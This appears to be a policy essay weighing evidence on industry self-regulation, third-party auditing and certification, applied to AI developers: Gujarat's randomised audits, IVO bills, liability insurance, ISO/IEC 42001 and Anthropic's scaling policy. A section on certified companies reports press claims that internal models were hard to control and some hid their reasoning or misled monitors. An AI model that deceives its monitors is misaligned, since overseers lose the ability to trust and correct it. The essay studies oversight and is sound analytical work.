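The American chemical industry offers a second test. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that all members had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members assessed their own progress, so at first Responsible Care was closer to a pledge than a certificate.

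King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied about 1,500 chemical firms, using the toxic emissions their plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, as were firms in dirtier lines of business.

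Most of the early members presumably belonged to the trade association already, so they hadn't joined because of Responsible Care. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of adverse selection. They were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but by a smaller margin than the early members. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately.

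Researchers disagree about how Responsible Care affected its members. King and Lenox found that members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than other firms, but the difference was no longer significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) estimated that the programme raised pollution at members' plants by 15.9%. To separate the programme's effect from the selection effect, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used facts that could predict whether a firm took part, such as whether it had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. This works only if earlier membership had no other connection with later pollution, which is hard to verify.

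The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. When they matched similar plants instead, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants each year, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same starting rate. Members may have concentrated on preventing another Bhopal and paid less attention to routine pollution. If so, a study that measured only one of these harms would have been misleading about the programme.

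From 2005, the trade association required every member to have its management system certified by outside auditors. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared members' plants with others before and after the change. In its preliminary estimates, certification reduced members' emissions relative to other plants, but members still polluted more than non-members. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

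Outside audits may not keep bad firms away unless failing one has consequences. When King and Lenox wrote, Responsible Care had never expelled a member for breaking its codes. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a comparison of four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile and paper industries. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier firms, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply. With only four programmes, other differences between them could explain the result, but TRUSTe fits the same pattern. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years.

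## Does it matter who chooses and pays the certifier?

TRUSTe depended on fees from the websites it certified, and AI certification bodies usually depend on fees from developers. Larkspur chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one next time if the auditor is too strict. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when factories can no longer choose their auditors. The researchers randomly selected which factories lost that choice, so a selection effect can't easily explain the results.

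### Audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire and pay an auditor for an environmental audit every year. The auditor spends about a day at the factory in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable, even though the rules against cheating look strict. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, and no team may audit more than 15 factories a year. An audit firm can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for filing a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average,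 while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
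- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

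Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

### What the new system changed

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant. When the colleges repeated the readings, they found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Some factories were much cleaner than their audits showed, probably because writing down a passing figure was cheaper than measuring.

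| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many narrow passes.

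Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, including 15 of the 34 firms in 2010, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't chosen them. The new system therefore changed how auditors reported, though its higher pay may also have attracted better auditors.

The new system also reduced the factories' pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, which account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had good reason to think the high readings were genuine.

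The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be chance. Even a large fall in pollution could leave a factory above the limits. At factories whose wastewater received no further treatment, one measure of organic waste averaged 191 milligrams per litre, compared with a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would bring that average down to about 148, still nearly five times the limit.

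The dirtiest factories seem to have improved most, and they were also punished most severely. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water at about 10% of the factories. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the factories expected the regulator to act on the results. An honest AI certifier would have less influence if nobody punished or avoided developers that failed.

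### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more factories, and some parts may work only in combination. Without repeat checks, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business even with some repeat checks. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests has a reason to skip them, no matter who pays the fee.

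The bonus for accuracy is easier to examine because it started a year later. Reported pollution under the new system fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. Reports under the old system showed no such jump. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but the evidence for this comes from a comparison over time, not from the randomised design.

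Tentative evidence also supports repeat checks. After the colleges checked one of an audit firm's clients under the old system, the firm's reports on factories under that system became more accurate, even though its pay didn't depend on them. Extra income alone doesn't explain the improvement, because firms that earned more from the new system continued to report less pollution at their other clients.

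A funder that copied only the central fund might therefore be disappointed. Repeat checks would be harder for AI than for chimneys. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated the auditor's checks with the same methods, typically about ten days later. Larkspur could have replaced its model by then, so it would have to keep the tested version, with the same instructions and tools, for a second assessor.

### An argument for letting sellers pay

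Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue in *Certification and Market Transparency* that certification reveals more to the market when sellers buy it than when buyers do, which seems to conflict with the Gujarat results. If developers buy certification, a clinic can infer that an uncertified developer probably has something to hide, but if clinics buy it, the lack of a check reveals nothing about the product.

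Suppose an AI assistant from a careful developer is worth $300,000 to a clinic and costs $200,000 to make, while one from a careless developer is worth $50,000 to the clinic and costs nothing to make. Half of the developers are careful, and a certifier charges $40,000 for an honest check.

If developers pay for the checks, every careful developer gets a certificate and charges $300,000. A careless developer doesn't apply, because it would be paying for a check that confirms its faults. Clinics then know that any uncertified assistant is worth $50,000, so they don't overpay.

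If clinics pay, a careful developer can signal its quality only by asking for a high price, say $250,000, and a careless developer can ask for the same. Clinics won't check every offer, because careless developers would then stop pretending and the checks would be wasted. But if clinics never checked, every careless developer would pretend. The balance comes when a quarter of the careless developers ask for $250,000 and clinics check 80% of the offers at that price:

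- One in five of these offers comes from a careless developer, so a check saves a clinic $40,000 on average, exactly what it costs.
- A careless developer that pretends succeeds one time in five, so it earns $50,000 on average, the same as by being honest.

In 4% of the high-priced offers, a clinic pays $250,000 for an assistant worth $50,000.

A certifier that sells to buyers also has a reason to keep them uncertain, since a buyer who already knows the quality won't pay for a check. In Stahl and Strausz's model, such a certifier sets the price that leaves the market least informed. A certifier earns more by selling to sellers, so Stahl and Strausz see no need for a rule about who pays. However, they find that buyer-paid certification may be better for society if a subsidy keeps the price of checks below cost, which could interest a foundation or a government.

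In Stahl and Strausz's model, the certifier always tells the truth, but auditors in Gujarat often did not. Stahl and Strausz call corruption a primary concern but leave it out, partly because a bad seller would want to bribe the certifier no matter who paid for certification. This holds for bribes, but a factory in Gujarat could hire a more lenient auditor instead of bribing one. Sellers in the model can't do this because there is only one certifier.

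The two findings are compatible because they concern different choices. In the model, the market benefits from sellers deciding whether to apply, not from their choosing who examines them. A voluntary AI scheme could charge Larkspur a fee and let it decide whether to apply, but have someone else assign the certifier. Clinics could still learn something from a missing certificate, and certifiers would win no business by being lenient. If certification is compulsory, as audits were in Gujarat, clinics would learn little from a developer's decision to apply, so there is even less reason to let developers choose their certifiers.

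A certifier also has to consider where it gets the product it tests. Stahl and Strausz describe how Stiftung Warentest, a German product-testing organisation, used to order samples from manufacturers. It now buys products from shops because it found that manufacturers had tampered with the samples. An AI certifier could similarly test Larkspur's assistant through an ordinary customer account. That would catch a developer that submits a safer version for testing than it sells, but like any product test, it would miss dangers inside the company.

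### What certification by an IVO would earn

Several American proposals would have governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify AI developers or systems. The non-profit Fathom campaigns for the idea. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the government sets safety goals, IVOs work out how to test for them, and developers volunteer for certification. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's work on "regulatory markets" and describes three versions that offer developers different rewards:

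| Proposal | Status | Participation | What certification earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | Starts October 2027 | Voluntary | Evidence in some lawsuits |
| California's SB 813 | Failed | Voluntary | A shield from tort liability |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Required of the largest developers | Compliance with the law |

Tort liability is the duty to compensate people for harm. Weil also reports that Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs.

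**Connecticut.** The pilot first appeared in section 33 of Senate Bill 5, a broad AI law that the law firm Hunton dates to 27 May 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as House Bill 5222, repealed that section and put a similar pilot in its section 47. The new pilot takes effect on 1 October 2027 and ends on 31 March 2031.

The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant must say which harms it will cover, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure that risk. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that the state sets the safety outcomes in the pilot, but under the act the IVO proposes them and the department decides whether to approve the IVO. The same organisation could therefore write the standard and test developers against it, although Fathom wants to separate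 those jobs. The relevant section of the act doesn't specify who pays. Applicants must have policies to avoid conflicts of interest, but nothing prevents a developer from choosing the most lenient IVO.

The reward is modest. Suppose an IVO has certified Larkspur's assistant for the risk of missed emergencies, and a patient sues after the assistant misses one. Larkspur could present the certificate as evidence. It couldn't if the patient sued over leaked messages, a risk the certificate didn't cover. Nor could it if the state took Larkspur to court. Larkspur would also lose the benefit if it had acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, describes the same limits.

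An IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use. The department can remove an IVO if a model it certified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and that harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then it may know how many developers have joined, but probably not whether certification prevented injuries or influenced a court.

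California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. Weil objects that such a shield would give developers less reason to take care beyond what the certificate requires.

Suppose Larkspur has a 2% chance each year of an accident for which it would owe $10 million, an expected cost of $200,000. Suppose also that a certificate used as evidence would reduce its chance of losing the lawsuit by a quarter. The table shows what the certificate would be worth, and what Larkspur would save by then halving the risk of an accident:

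| Legal effect of the certificate | Value to Larkspur per year | Saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 |
| Evidence in court | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Full shield | $200,000 | $0 |

A full shield would attract more applicants, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to a careless developer.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to Fathom, the draft would have had a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, license IVOs. If a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, an IVO would have alerted federal and state attorneys general, who could have gone to court to stop it. Weil says the bill itself would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

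Supporters describe the IVOs' work in slightly different ways. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a Fathom author in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to a crash test and contrasts it with an audit of whether a lab kept its word. Auditing risk management sounds more like certifying a management system. An IVO could do both, but a developer might find it easier to choose a lenient auditor if the assessment relied mainly on judging the developer's procedures.

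A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they usually choose and pay the auditors who decide. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law that put these auditors under supervision didn't require it.

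### Would developers choose lenient referees?

Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, thinks IVOs would have the same conflict of interest as the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities could shop for the most favourable rating, and the agencies competed for their business. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

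IVO supporters reply that the government would supervise the market. Under Fathom's proposal, an IVO that failed to stay independent of the industry would lose its licence. How well this deters leniency depends on how likely the IVO is to lose its licence and how much it relies on each client. Suppose an IVO has ten equally profitable clients and one threatens to leave unless it gets a certificate it doesn't deserve. Refusing would cost the IVO a tenth of its profit, while agreeing would put all of it at risk, so leniency is more profitable only if the chance of losing the licence is below 10%. With just two clients, that threshold rises to 50%. There are only a few leading AI developers, so an IVO that specialised in them would be closer to the two-client case.

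Weil objects that the government would need considerable expertise to catch lenient IVOs, while the case for IVOs rests on the government lacking that expertise. This is a serious problem, but the reform in Gujarat offers a partial answer. Auditors there had cheated even though the regulator could strike them off, and the new system added routine checks of a sample of their readings. A government could likewise pay a second IVO to repeat some of the first one's tests, and look closely only when the results differed. This would work best for measurable results, such as the share of emergencies missed.

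Another reply is to stop developers from choosing their certifier. Fathom calls OpenAI's proposal the weakest on independence because developers would hire their own auditors. Anthropic's proposal, as Fathom describes it, includes pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom also concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory verification.

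Tech Policy Press published a plan for a fund that would select and pay the assessors of general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run it, and philanthropists could contribute. This resembles the first two parts of the Gujarat system. The fund would also need to check its assessors' work, because an assessor who can't lose a client could still save money by doing a poor job.

### Insurance instead of IVOs

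Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do so, and pay for the harm if it got the assessment wrong. The developer would still choose the insurer, but an insurer that won business through lenient assessments would have to pay more in claims.

In the earlier example, Larkspur's accidents would cost an insurer $200,000 a year on average. If the insurer underestimated Larkspur's risk and charged $100,000, it would lose $100,000 a year. An IVO that made the same mistake would still collect its fee. Larkspur would also have a reason to become safer, because halving its risk could save it up to $100,000 in premiums. LawAI adds that insurers still gain from reducing risk after they sell a policy. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how customers drive.

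Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. The mark is widely trusted even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, because they needed to know which electrical equipment might burn down the buildings they insured. He thinks manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today because the people the products could hurt are mostly the buyers, who therefore want strict tests.

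AI can harm people who never chose it. A company attacked by a rogue model may have no contract with the developer or the model's user. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, told Fortune (2026) that large corporate customers might demand audits to make sure models work as promised and have no hidden risks. Buyers have good reason to care whether models work as promised, but they may not pay to prevent harm to strangers. Brundage founded a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits. Its funders include Fathom and the insurer AIUC, which both have a stake in how this debate turns out.

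The record of cyber insurance is a reason for caution. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them safer. AI insurers have a similar problem, because they can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. They might charge careful and careless developers much the same, or underprice the risk to win customers. Insurers would therefore need good certifiers too, but under Weil's plan those certifiers would answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong.

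Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues that insurers can't price AI risk until the government sets clear liability standards. That is a fair point, but it doesn't favour IVOs in particular, and a liability shield would leave less for insurers to cover. Weil argues that a lack of past data need not stop insurers, because they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. They charge more when they are unsure, which gives developers a reason to make their systems easier to assess. Policies would last a year and cover the whole developer, and a major change, such as a new training run for a leading model, would trigger a reassessment.

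Insurance works worst for catastrophes. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a small chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. It can't lose more than it owns, so it would pay at most 1% of the damage. If the law required $50 billion of insurance, the developer and insurer together would still pay at most 6%. Weil accepts that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

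Weil would fill the gap in several ways. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and the government would directly oversee the risks that premiums don't reflect. All the leading developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could also impose punitive damages after near misses. He also expects ordinary insurance to help a little, because better security and closer monitoring reduce both small and large risks.

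Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and keep it voluntary for injuries and property damage. Weil's proposal is strongest on those ordinary harms, where an insurer can afford to pay. Neither plan puts enough of the assessor's money at stake for catastrophes, so the choice of assessor and the checks on its work matter most for those risks.

### Assessors inside AI companies

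Some leading developers already give outside evaluators access, without any law on IVOs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

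| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Control over what the assessor publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| White House commitment | Each company | To be settled |

The companies that hire auditors for the White House will presumably pay them, as Gujarat's factories did. Embedded assessors may be influenced less by money than by the need for access. Even an assessor that took no fee from Anthropic or OpenAI would need the company's permission to continue, and might avoid a harsh conclusion for fear of losing access. METR is somewhat protected because it works at both companies, though a dispute with one could make the other wary.

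These arrangements give assessors inside access, which random assignment can't provide and which Brundage and colleagues warned independent outsiders may lack. Six people who work almost like employees can notice problems that no test would reveal. They don't have to issue a certificate, so the company can't press them for a pass, although it can still hope for a favourable report.

A developer's right to redact the report is harder to judge. Developers have good reason to remove details that would help a thief steal their model, but readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result. An independent person with access to the full report could check the redactions and say whether they change the report's conclusions.

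The White House commitment most resembles the old system in Gujarat, because each company will hire its own auditor. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows what the auditors will have to check. With only six companies, the government could cheaply borrow from the Gujarat experiment by approving a list of auditors, assigning them at random and having a second auditor repeat part of each audit.

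## Have certificates and pledges changed what AI developers do?

Several leading AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and many have made public safety pledges, which nobody certifies. There is little direct evidence on what either has changed. Most research on the standard reports what managers think of it. The clearest account of a commitment changing a developer's conduct concerns Anthropic's pledge and comes from the employee who led the effort to loosen that pledge.

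### What managers think of ISO/IEC 42001

*Assessment of the Benefits of the ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System* (Mazzinghy, Silva and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 possible benefits of the standard, which 44 people in Brazilian logistics rated for relevance from 0 to 10. Customer satisfaction, efficiency, innovation, company image and competitive advantage ranked highest. The paper concludes that adopting the standard improves processes and cuts costs.

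The ratings don't support that conclusion, because one of the 15 benefits would rank highest even if none were real. The researchers didn't count incidents or check whether any company changed its practices, and they took many of the benefits from research on older standards such as ISO 9001. They acknowledge a lack of data on ISO/IEC 42001 itself.

Surveys like this can look like stronger evidence once other researchers cite them. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, list the Brazilian survey among empirical studies that report benefits after companies implemented the standard. A reader would assume that someone had measured those companies.

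BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, conducted 16 interviews at organisations that had started using the standard early. Adams, in *Lessons from businesses adopting the world’s first AI Management System standard*, reports that these organisations expected the standard to reassure customers and set them apart from competitors, and that they used it as a checklist to find gaps in how they managed AI. Finding an AI system that nobody was supervising could make a company safer, but Adams describes the overlooked uses as missed opportunities, not unmanaged risks. Organisations that already managed AI risk well valued the standard partly because it validated their existing practices, so it may have changed little there. Most organisations thought they would probably seek certification later, which means few could have described the effect of an audit.

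Another certification body, Bureau Veritas, published a testimonial from its client Siili Solutions, a digital development company (*How ISO 42001 Helps Organizations Build Trust in AI*, 2026). This is even weaker evidence, because a certifier can quote only its happiest clients.

### What one company changed

*TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes Sidekick, an assistant that the British arm of the logistics company TVS Supply Chain Solutions built to answer employees' questions using company documents and computer code. Three of the paper's six authors worked for the company.

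The company started by comparing the standard's requirements with the management systems it already had for information security, quality and other matters. It found three areas that needed work:

- **Risks.** The AI team started a library of research reviews and case studies, which employees could read or search through Sidekick.
- **Monitoring.** The company began building a system to record how many messages employees sent, how long Sidekick took to answer and which departments used it.
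- **Improvement.** Researchers interviewed 24 people in the IT department and used their answers to plan changes.

These are changes in conduct, but the monitoring measured only how much employees used Sidekick, not whether its answers were right. Employees sent more than 500 prompts in the first two months and more than 250 in the next two. In the interviews, 16 people praised Sidekick's searches and 13 wanted more technical detail. Reyero Lobo and colleagues present the usage figures as a starting point for measures of safety, such as, possibly, a channel for reporting incidents.

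It is hard to know how much of this the standard caused. Most companies that launch a new tool want to know whether anyone uses it, so TVS would probably have counted messages anyway. The research library seems more likely to be a response to the standard. The paper doesn't report that the company had earned a certificate, so these changes came from preparing for one.

### The missing comparison

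Nobody seems to have published a comparison of certified and uncertified AI developers before and after certification. To make one, researchers would need incident records like those in the workplace studies. They would also need to know when each developer began preparing, when it was certified, and which teams and products the certificate covered.

Public lists of incidents can't fill the gap. Muhammad and colleagues drew on more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Such cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens for a given amount of use. Suppose a certified developer has 50 reported incidents and 500 million users, while an uncertified one has 5 incidents and 10 million users. The certified developer has ten times as many incidents but a fifth of the rate, 0.1 per million users compared with 0.5. The rates could also mislead,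 because journalists pay more attention to famous companies. An incident involving a product outside the certificate's scope would reveal nothing about the audit.

Researchers could study what developers do more easily than they could study harm. They could ask when a developer began testing every release, who could block a launch and how long staff took to fix a known problem. Auditors see records like these at the first audit and every year afterwards, so certification bodies could publish anonymised findings. These findings would not show what a developer did before it started preparing for the first audit.

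### Certified companies whose staff fear their own models

CEPA lists both Anthropic and OpenAI as certificate holders. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, described models that were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

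OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The Axios report doesn't show that the certificates were wrong, because they attest only that the companies have a process for managing AI risks. A company can have such a process and still build a model that it doesn't yet know how to control. A good process would produce roughly this outcome, in which employees recognise the danger and the model stays unreleased. The certificates also may not apply to these models, because each company chooses what its certificate covers.

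The report doesn't show that certification worked, either. Both companies are certified, so it includes no uncertified lab for comparison. Researchers who saw a model deceive its monitors would presumably be about as likely to raise fears whether or not certification had improved their company's procedures, so the report should barely change anyone's opinion of the certificate.

It would be more useful to know whether the companies' risk assessments had listed loss of control before the tests revealed it, whether a named person could stop a model's training, and whether an auditor had ever asked about either. An audit file might contain this information, but customers see only the certificate.

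Testing the models themselves would also help. There is a precedent in industrial control systems. Surve and colleagues describe how IEC 62443, a series of technical standards for a system's design and components, complements the management-system standard ISO/IEC 27001.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

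Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question, using only what the company had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

| Companies | Average score |
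|---|---|
| All 16 | 53.3% |
| 7 that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| 8 that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, though Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which isn't always what they did. A company that protected its model weights well but kept the details secret would get no points. Ten or eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights, and the public evidence can't show which of them protected their weights well. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has 0% in the text and 100% in the table.

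Other points were too easy to earn. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that didn't make such models got full marks. Without the four questions on marking, the overall average falls to about 47%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to advertise that. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public safety information with the government.

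Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company had changed because of its promise. The researchers' automated search looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so it could give credit for work done before signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' practices fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect if those practices came before the promise.

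A difference-in-differences estimate would also need scores from before July 2023, and scores for similar companies that never signed.

Wang and colleagues want future commitments to be more precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. A certifier could help most where public verification isn't possible. For example, an auditor could inspect a company's security without publishing anything a thief could use, and could then distinguish companies that neglect security from those that keep their measures private.

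### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards if a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability. If the company couldn't put them in place in time, it was to pause development and deployment. In February 2026 the company dropped the commitment to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's pledge, its Responsible Scaling Policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old version made the company's models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). The work concentrated on requests that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had to build filters into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to use the filters too. Many of the people involved had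 other priorities, but the policy gave them a common goal, and a responsible officer met regularly with the departments. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy.

Karnofsky is describing a treatment effect, and he saw much of the work from inside. But this is one person's judgement of what would have happened otherwise, and he had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He also doubts whether this protection was worth all the effort it took.

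The policy may have influenced other companies as well. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so, though some may have been responding to the same public and political pressure as Anthropic.

**Why Anthropic dropped the pledge.** Anthropic had expected tests to show when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended. Governments acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought one company might not be able to achieve some of the later safeguards. An executive told TIME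 that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky says this put pressure on the company's risk assessments. An outside certifier could have helped by deciding whether a model was dangerous, though it would have had to rely on the same ambiguous tests.

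The pledge seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct while compliance was manageable. Karnofsky thinks that meeting the next requirements could have meant pausing for years, and Anthropic changed the policy before reaching that point.

Critics Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a promise. They say that a pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and that a published report on the same danger will attract less attention. They add that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

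Many people also felt misled. Since its second version, the old policy had included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed a draft of the new policy, told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because safety methods weren't keeping up with its models (Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026)).

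Williams and Freund are fairly positive about the new policy overall, because they think it is better to drop a promise than to keep one the company wouldn't follow. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but the company has completed at least one early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. By October 2026 it had built an automated system to find jailbreaks, which it had planned to finish by January 2027. However, Anthropic chose the goal itself, was already moderately confident of achieving it, and judged whether it had succeeded.

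A company can revise a standard it wrote itself. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. It couldn't have revised ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way. It could give up a voluntary certificate, but it would then have to stop displaying the label, and customers might notice.

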